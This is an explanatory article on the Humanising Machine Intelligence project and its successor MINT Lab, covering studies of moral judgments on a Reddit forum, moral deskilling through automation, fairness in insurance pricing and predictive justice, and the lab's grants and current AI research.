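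The team collected 148,691 posts from June 2013 to April 2020 and kept 108,307 after removing short posts, posts with few comments and those without a verdict. It used the 102,998 posts from before 2020 to find topics and held back the rest for testing. The team used latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together. This method represents each topic as a set of word probabilities and each post as a mixture of topics, ignoring word order. The model scored best on a statistical measure of fit with about 40 topics, but several of these were too large and vague to be useful, so the team chose 70.

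Each cluster was only a list of words that occur together, so six of the authors, both philosophers and computer scientists, named the clusters by hand. For each cluster, three of them independently proposed a name after reading its ten most typical words and a sample of six posts. They agreed exactly on 17 clusters, differed only in wording on 41, settled nine by discussion and gave up on three. After they merged clusters with the same name, 47 topics remained, which covered 94% of the posts used for clustering.

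Computer science and philosophy shared the work of naming the topics. The authors did not list who did what else, but the other contributions are fairly easy to separate by subject. Computer science provided the clustering and the ways of checking it. Philosophy provided a broad definition of a dilemma, which includes choices where neither option is a duty but one will earn praise and the other blame. It also provided questions about the results, such as whether morality is really separate from etiquette. The prominence of "communication" and "manners" among the topics suggests that how people do something can matter morally as well as what they do.

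The 94% figure counts posts whose main cluster had a name, whether or not the name fitted. To check the fit, the team asked 285 people to choose topics for posts from a short list. On posts new to the software, 59% of answers included its first choice of topic, and 82% included at least one of its first two. When the team replaced the third and fourth options with random topics, participants picked each of those about 8% of the time. They chose 1.7 topics per post on average, and the software's first two choices were usually close in probability. The team concluded that a pair of topics, such as family and money, describes most dilemmas better than a single topic does.

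Topics also seemed to affect each other. Verdicts against people in disputes about both family and money contained words connected with sanctity more often than verdicts on either topic alone. If moral considerations interact like this, a designer can't score each one separately and add up the results, because the weight of one depends on which others are present. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from counting how often words from a dictionary of moral terms appeared in the verdicts. 43% of the verdicts contained none of these words, including one that criticised an employer for firing a bereaved worker without giving him a chance to improve.

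The forum's verdicts are not a guide to what is right. After 18 hours, a bot adopts the judgement in the highest-scoring comment as the verdict on the post. The voters are self-selected and usually hear only one side, and the forum's rules exclude disputes about violence, revenge and reproductive autonomy. Even a representative vote would show only what people believe, and a majority can be wrong about both family quarrels and welfare systems.

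### How other people's verdicts change a judgement

Readers of the forum see other people's opinions as well as the story. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much those opinions alone affect people's moral judgments. Six of the seven researchers who wrote the 2022 study also worked on this one. Other funders supported the experiment, so it is better described as a successor to HMI's work than as a product of it.

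The team chose 135 dilemmas from the earlier collection, deliberately including many on which the forum had split fairly evenly. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of them, giving a verdict and their confidence in it. Participants then saw how the forum had divided, how certain each side had sounded, or both, but no arguments. A control group saw none of this and labelled the dilemma's topic instead. Everyone then judged the dilemma again. The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if they kept the verdict and became more confident.

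| What participants saw | Judgements weakened | Judgements strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others' views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided the forum was | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

These are shares of judgements, not people, and the last column excludes judgements that already had the highest confidence. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so the displays very probably caused the overall differences. Seeing how divided others were tripled the rates of both weakening and strengthening, so the display didn't simply make people doubt themselves.

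Being in the minority mattered most. Among participants who saw only the division, those in the minority weakened 27.3% of their judgements, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra ten percentage points of disagreement multiplied the odds of weakening by about 1.6. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the overall effect, because participants' own verdicts determined which side they were on. People who reach an unusual verdict may be more likely to weaken their judgements for other reasons, although the model accounted for their initial confidence.

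Certainty had a less consistent effect. When participants saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move more towards a side the more confident it was. When they could also see how the forum had divided, those with confident allies still tended to weaken their judgements less, but their opponents' confidence made no clear difference. This could help a minority hold on to a sound view, or just as easily to a mistaken one. The experiment can't show which happened, because it didn't measure whether judgements improved. It also measured only immediate changes.

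### Whether automation erodes moral skill

The participants who changed their minds had learned a few percentages but no reasons. Lazar, Benn and their colleagues worried that machines might come to give people moral verdicts regularly in much the same form. Their Templeton-funded project was about moral skill, the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and to judge and act well. According to ANU's project description, people lose skill at tasks they automate, so they may also lose moral skill now that they are automating moral decisions in areas such as criminal justice, welfare and recruitment.

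AI could weaken people's moral judgement in two ways. People may need practice to develop moral judgement, and automation takes that practice away. Or they may defer to systems that give reliable answers without reasons, and so stop thinking about the reasons for themselves. The applicants imagined an AI that replaced a high court and issued rulings without analysis. Lawyers would learn to predict its rulings, but their skill at legal reasoning would decline.

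The applicants acknowledged that people might be able to learn moral judgement purely by thinking, in which case losing practice would matter less. They expected to reply that a person with little experience is unlikely to notice what is morally relevant. They also thought that a loss of skill would do harm even if the machines worked well. Automated systems tend to fail on unusual cases, which people learn to handle by dealing with simple ones. Moral standards also change, and somebody has to be able to tell when a system trained on past decisions is out of date. Finally, people may have to use their own judgement in decisions that seriously affect others if they are to treat them with respect.

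The argument relies on an analogy with other skills, because moral automation is too new for long-term studies. The applicants suggested an experiment in which people make moral decisions with no automation, some automation or complete automation, and then get a chance to cheat on a task. This would test a short-term effect on honesty rather than the loss of a skill over years.

Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, developed the analogy for one skill, paying attention well. In their view, attention can go right or wrong in what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. Someone who watches a child struggling in the water only because they fear a lawsuit is attending to the right thing for a poor reason. They compared this skill to a bicycle mechanic's, which also has standards of success, improves with practice and is shaped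 by the available tools. A child who stares at a person in a wheelchair, for instance, may learn from other people's reactions how to attend respectfully. MINT's *Templeton World Charity Foundation* page connects Schuster's work with the grant.

They pointed out that drivers who rely on an automatic gearbox get worse at changing gears by hand, and people who rely on Google Maps are more likely to get lost when their phone dies. The comparison is plausible for practice, but their evidence about attention is weaker. They cited research in which people who often used several media at once were more easily distracted. Easily distracted people may be more inclined to use several media at once, and the finding concerns attention in general, not moral attention or recommender systems.

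The analogy also depends on how much practice automation removes. A system that decides welfare claims takes practice away from officials, but most people exercise moral judgement mainly among family, friends and colleagues. Communication and relationships were the most common topics in the Reddit study, and an algorithm for courts or welfare offices has little effect on them. Recommender systems are more relevant because they affect private life. Schuster and Lazar cited figures showing that the average internet user spends over six and a half hours a day online, including about two and a half on social media.

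A gearbox generally does what the driver wants, whereas platforms have strong incentives to build recommender systems that keep people engaged. If a user is more likely to click on gossip than on a depressed friend's posts, the system will tend to show the gossip. This harm can occur without any loss of skill. It fits the ethical gravity thesis, because a system that maximised engagement more accurately would still have the wrong goal.

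Schuster and Lazar also thought that something would be missing even if a recommender system always directed people to the right things. Someone who thinks of a depressed friend only when her posts appear is failing as a friend, while someone who uses the feed to keep up with her out of concern would notice if she stopped posting. This is a good reason to care about people's motives, but it does not show that using the feed turns concerned friends into neglectful ones.

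Technology might also strengthen moral skill. The Templeton applicants suggested that a robot that shopped and cooked could leave parents more time for their children, and that AI could help philosophers compare their judgements across many more cases. Schuster and Lazar considered whether generative AI could filter information in ways that support people's attention. Shannon Vallor's earlier work on moral deskilling influenced both projects. According to HMI's news page, her lecture at its launch had argued against trying to build humane technology that does moral reasoning for people, and in favour of humanising technology that makes them better able to act as moral agents.

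HMI adopted part of this view. In its work on human-AI interaction, it aimed for systems that help people act better instead of making better decisions for them, but in its work on algorithmic ethics it still tried to build moral considerations into autonomous machines. Vallor's approach is easiest to follow where a person has time to decide. A self-driving car can't consult its passenger before an emergency stop, so its designers have to settle the moral questions beforehand. A welfare agency has more time. For the kind of system it might use, the Templeton applicants proposed a compromise in which the system would pass a random sample of decisions to people to keep them in practice, and handle the rest itself. Those people would probably need to decide before seeing the machine's answer, because people readily defer to automated systems.

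## How the project led to MINT Lab

Lazar stepped down as leader of HMI soon after the moral skill project began. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he led HMI from 2018 to 2021 and left the role to take up a Future Fellowship, an Australian Research Council grant to an individual researcher. The council awarded him A$1,020,698 in 2021 for a project on legitimate AI, which he called "Automatic Authorities", a term from his HMI work on explanation. ANU's record of the fellowship, *Automatic Authorities*, gives its dates as 20 April 2022 to 20 July 2026 and lists launching a new field, the political philosophy of AI, among its aims. The fellowship continued work begun at HMI, where Lazar and Benn had already published in that field.

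The new lab appeared in the same month. On 5 April, the ANU School of Philosophy's *Congratulations to Seth Lazar!* (2022) described him as a principal investigator of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab and as HMI's "Chief Investigator and Founding Lead". He had therefore stayed in HMI after he stopped leading it. The lab launched three weeks later with a public lecture in Canberra by Jamie Susskind, a barrister who writes about technology and politics. According to the ANU Research School of Social Sciences' *Jamie Susskind Lecture* (2022), 90 people came, and HMI, Lazar's fellowship and the Australian Academy of Science supported the event.

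HMI continued alongside the lab. Xie was director by April 2023, according to UT Austin, though it is unclear when she took the post. Besides the research on Reddit and online attention, she was then presenting Smallset Timeline, a tool that draws a comic strip of the changes researchers make to a dataset before they use it. These changes can affect what a model learns, and people who see only the finished dataset cannot check them.

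When and how HMI ended is also unclear. At the launch, ANU promised funding for at least three years, until August 2022, and HMI continued beyond that. MINT Lab later reported that one of its members, Michael Barnes, was on a team with a seed grant from HMI for research on robots that avoid recording sensitive information in public places. The report is undated, but it appears between news of a 2023 grant and news of one starting in April 2024, so HMI was probably still giving out money around then. ANU doesn't seem to have announced a closure, and the project may have wound down as its funds ran out.

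### A collective and a lab

HMI had one large source of money, the university. Lazar puts the total at A$5.5 million, a million more than the minimum ANU had promised. The money supported a group of senior academics, whereas MINT Lab has one principal investigator and has depended on external grants he has won.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Australian Research Council | A$1,020,698 | Legitimate AI (the Future Fellowship) |
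| 2022 | Australian Research Council | A$495,000 | AI in insurance |
| 2022 | Google | US$10,000 | Social effects of language models |
| 2023 | AI2050 | US$50,000 | Building up the philosophy of computing |
| 2024 | OpenAI | US$50,000 | A "moral conscience" for AI agents |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing, a donor-advised fund | US$480,000 | AI safety |
| 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | US$999,886 | Social effects of language model agents |
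| 2024 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | US$500,000 | AI safety |

Lazar was the sole investigator on at least five of the eight grants. The 2024 grants totalled about US$2 million, all for AI safety or for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Neither topic was among HMI's four themes in 2020. A lab that depends on grants has to study what funders will pay for, although Lazar's interests and the funders' may both have shifted because the technology changed.

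The lab is also more focused on philosophy than HMI was. MINT Lab lists 13 staff and students, not counting visitors, and 11 of them give philosophy as a field, often combined with another such as law or engineering. But the lab kept some ties to HMI. Benn and Clifford, both former HMI fellows, are among its alumni, and it reused HMI's invitation to doctoral applicants from all five disciplines, including the reference to "HMI PhD students". Not everyone in the lab shares Lazar's views. *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), a lab publication by Karlan and Kugelberg, challenges the common view that individuals have a right to explanations of automated decisions.

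### Which risks an insurance price should reflect

HMI's work on insurance continued at the lab with almost the same people. In 2020 Lazar wrote a paper for an actuaries' conference with Dimitri Semenovich, Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute, and Chris Dolman of Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest insurer. They asked when an insurer may use a "rating factor", a fact about a customer, such as age or postcode, used in setting the price.

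Insurers often use rules of thumb to choose pricing factors, according to Gradient Institute's *Ethics of insurance pricing*. They ask whether competitors use the factor, whether it predicts claims well, and whether customers would expect it. The four authors argued that an insurer can have good reason to reject a factor that is lawful and predictive. They used theories of fair procedure and fair distribution to divide risk into types, then judged each factor using those types.

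MINT Lab explains that the types matter because people should bear the cost of some risks themselves, while society should spread the cost of others, and a machine-learning model that predicts claims may not be able to distinguish them. Suppose one driver habitually speeds and another has to commute through a dangerous junction. If they are equally likely to crash, the model sets the same price for both, even though the first driver could slow down and the second may have no other way to get to work. Some data may also be wrong to use, even if it predicts claims well.

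An insurer that could foresee every claim would charge each customer the cost of their own losses, so customers would no longer share risk. In the Australian Research Council's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lazar warned that individualised predictions could threaten "the social function of insurance" and bring new kinds of discrimination and invasions of privacy.

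In 2022 the council awarded the group a Linkage grant, which funds research with partners outside universities. MINT Lab's *MINT Leads Successful AUD950k Linkage Project* lists A$495,000 from the council, A$350,000 from IAG and A$100,000 from ANU. Lazar led the project. Dolman and Caetano joined him again, along with Davis and Clifford from HMI and Kimberlee Weatherall from the University of Sydney's law school. In April 2022 the team could be described as either MINT Lab's or HMI's. The lab claimed the project as its own and named HMI as a collaborator, while Dela Cruz (2022), writing for a research centre that worked with the team, described Lazar as coming from "ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence group".

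The team planned workshops for designers, practical guidance, proposals for regulation and new algorithms. HMI had hoped to do this sort of design work with companies, and had used insurance pricing as its example. The project's start slipped from April 2022 to February 2023, and its end from December 2024 to February 2026, according to the Australian Research Council's official grant record, *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Actuaries Digital's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of AI* (2023) reported that Weatherall and Dolman introduced the project at an international congress of actuaries in 2023.

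The insurer IAG funded about 37% of a study of how insurers should behave, and employed one of the investigators. The partnership gave the researchers access to people who set prices, but it also gave IAG an interest in the study's recommendations.

### A theory of predictive justice

An insurer first predicts a customer's risk and then decides what to charge. The paper on rating factors was about what insurers may take into account when setting a price. Lazar and Jake Stone, a doctoral student at ANU with training in law and data science, asked whether a prediction can be unjust before anyone acts on it.

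In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone argued that engineers have a moral responsibility of their own for how well a model works for different groups. On their principle, a model is just only if its makers could not improve it for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. This position falls between that of "minimalists", who want engineers to make models accurate and leave the social costs to policymakers, and that of "maximalists", who want people to build just societies and stop looking for abstract tests of a just algorithm.

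The principle allows unequal performance unless the makers could have narrowed the gap at reasonable cost. Lazar and Stone thought such a gap was a greater wrong if it had an objectionable cause. Their example is software that watches students during online exams and works worse for those with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. The wrong also grows with the power of whoever adopts the model, so it is greater for a government than for a small contractor.

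They gave two reasons for prioritising disadvantaged groups. First, medical research, censuses and sensors have long worked better for people who are already well off, and better models would help to repair that disparity. Second, makers who accept worse performance for disadvantaged groups help to sustain the habit of treating the advantaged as the standard case. Both reasons depend on a history of injustice, so the principle would not apply to a model that happened to work badly for a group without that history.

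Lazar and Stone thought it would be circular to judge only the decisions, because an official who wants to justify a decision by pointing to the prediction cannot do so if the prediction's merit depends on the decision. They also feared that engineers would adjust predictions to bring about the society they favoured, without asking voters. This concern applies Lazar's earlier argument about democratic legitimacy to limit what a well-meaning programmer may do. Lazar and Stone accepted that just decisions matter more than just predictions, but wanted people with proper authority to make those decisions.

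### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

The philosopher Brian Hedden had argued that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In one example, a model predicts which borrowers in two groups of 100 will default, and a lender flags everyone who scores 75%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 75%, flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged and default | 45 | 15 |
| Flagged but repay | 15 | 5 |
| Score 12.5%, not flagged | 40 | 80 |
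| Not flagged but default | 5 | 10 |
| Not flagged and repay | 35 | 70 |
| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |
| Share of defaulters missed | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

The scores are calibrated. In both groups, 75% of the people who score 75% default, as do 12.5% of those who score 12.5%, so a lender can interpret a score the same way for either group. But among people who would have repaid, those in group A are four and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

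The gap arises because more of group A score 75%. To bring A's rate of wrongful flags down to B's without changing the scores, the lender would have to leave about 47 of A's 60 high scorers unflagged, perhaps by lottery. Then people in group B could complain that the lender flags them while ignoring people in group A with the same score.

The dispute over COMPAS had the same form. ProPublica objected to the unequal rates of false alarms, and the program's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white people. Researchers have since proved that if one group has the predicted outcome more often than another, as A does here, no imperfect model can simultaneously equalise the share of negatives wrongly flagged, the share of positives missed and the share of flags that are correct.

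Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, concluded that most of the proposed tests of fairness are mistaken, whereas some other scholars concluded that fair prediction is impossible. He imagined giving people coins with different biases, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigning the people to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions from the same coins, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so it treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

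In room A, 12 people have coins marked 75% and eight have coins marked 12.5%. In room B, ten have coins marked 60% and ten have coins marked 40%. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room ends up with ten heads and ten tails. Yet the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten tails people in room A and four of the ten in room B, because room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden examined 11 statistical criteria of fairness and found that this algorithm fails all except calibration. He argued that because a perfectly fair algorithm can fail the other ten, none of them is necessary for fairness, even when the outcome is equally common in each group.

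He thought calibration was probably not enough for fairness, and that unequal error rates might still be evidence that something else is wrong. A fair prediction can also be used to make an unfair decision. In that case, society might do better to change the decision, or the conditions behind it, than the algorithm.

Lazar and Stone accepted Hedden's verdict on the coins but thought the example left out everything that makes unequal performance unjust. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and the predictions have no consequences. Hedden had anticipated part of this and extended the argument to loans and reoffending, where people's risks may result from injustice. But he still assigned people to rooms at random, so the rooms had no connection with that injustice. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises another reply, written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally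 distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

The two views are closer than they seem, because on both a difference in error rates is a reason to look for its cause. Suppose group A is disadvantaged, and one more question on the loan form would divide its 60 high scorers into 50 people with a 90% chance of default and ten with no chance. The new scores would also be calibrated, but the lender would wrongly flag five of A's 50 repayers instead of 15, and would miss no more defaulters than before. Lazar and Stone would criticise a lender who did not bother to ask the question. Hedden need not defend that lender, because he never said that every calibrated model is fair. If no such question exists, and the gap comes only from how the risks are spread, Lazar and Stone would object much less.

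The example shows a difficulty with Lazar and Stone's theory. The model wrongly flags more of A's repayers but misses more of B's defaulters, so it is unclear which group it serves worse. A seems worse off if flagged people lose a loan, but B seems worse off if they are offered free financial advice, because more of the people in B who need it go without. Engineers therefore have to know what the lender will do with the flags to decide which error is worse, but Lazar and Stone wanted to keep that out of the assessment. They proposed testing a model at a range of reasonable cut-offs, but any cut-off between 12.5% and 75% flags the same people in this example.

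*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that track crime patterns. In an unjust society, both spread their harms unevenly across demographic groups, yet one seems worse. The paper argues that neither predictive justice nor its main rivals can fully explain why.

### The move to Johns Hopkins

MINT Lab dates its move to the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University to January 2025, but the move probably took longer. Lazar lists himself as a professor at ANU until 2026 and as "incoming" at Johns Hopkins from 2026, and he spent six months of 2025 as a visiting researcher at Google. January 2025 may be when he accepted the post. Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar* now places him in Washington, DC, while the lab says he is still a professor at ANU.

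One of the lab's three current projects is on "normative competence", its term for the ability to recognise the reasons that bear on an action and to act on them. The project continues HMI's work on how to build moral considerations into machines, and the lab now studies in AI systems much of what the moral skill project studied in people. The method is new, because the lab tests language models directly. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar proposed that such tests assess the quality of a model's moral reasoning as well as whether its verdict is right. A model could match every verdict on a Reddit forum without identifying what mattered in each case. The lab also studies what it would mean for humans to share the world with another kind of morally competent agent, which was not among HMI's questions in 2020.

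The project on governing agents takes up HMI's themes of governance and personalisation. Benn and Lazar had worried about companies that use data to influence people at scale. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued that agents controlled by the dominant platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave, and they called for agents that answer to the user. In another paper, Lazar and three colleagues suggested that language model agents could recommend content in ways that serve people better than today's algorithms, a hope HMI had expressed for recommender systems in 2020. The newer questions are what rules agents should follow when they deal with each other, what infrastructure those dealings need, and how societies should handle the automation of office work.

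The third project is on political philosophy after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It grew out of HMI's work on legitimate power, which Lazar developed further in his 2023 Stanford lectures. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argued that computing has changed how people live together, while political philosophers have hardly revised their picture of society. He wanted the power that people exercise through algorithms to be used by those with proper authority, for good ends and by fair procedures, not abolished.

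When HMI launched in 2019, Lazar treated democracy as the settled way to choose the values in AI. But MINT Lab now describes the institutions that protect freedom and equality as "in freefall" and wants to help redesign them. In *Using LLMs to Advance Democratic Values* (2026), Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali proposed a limited role for language models in this work. They would keep the models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen public discussion, where citizens find information and hold their leaders to account.
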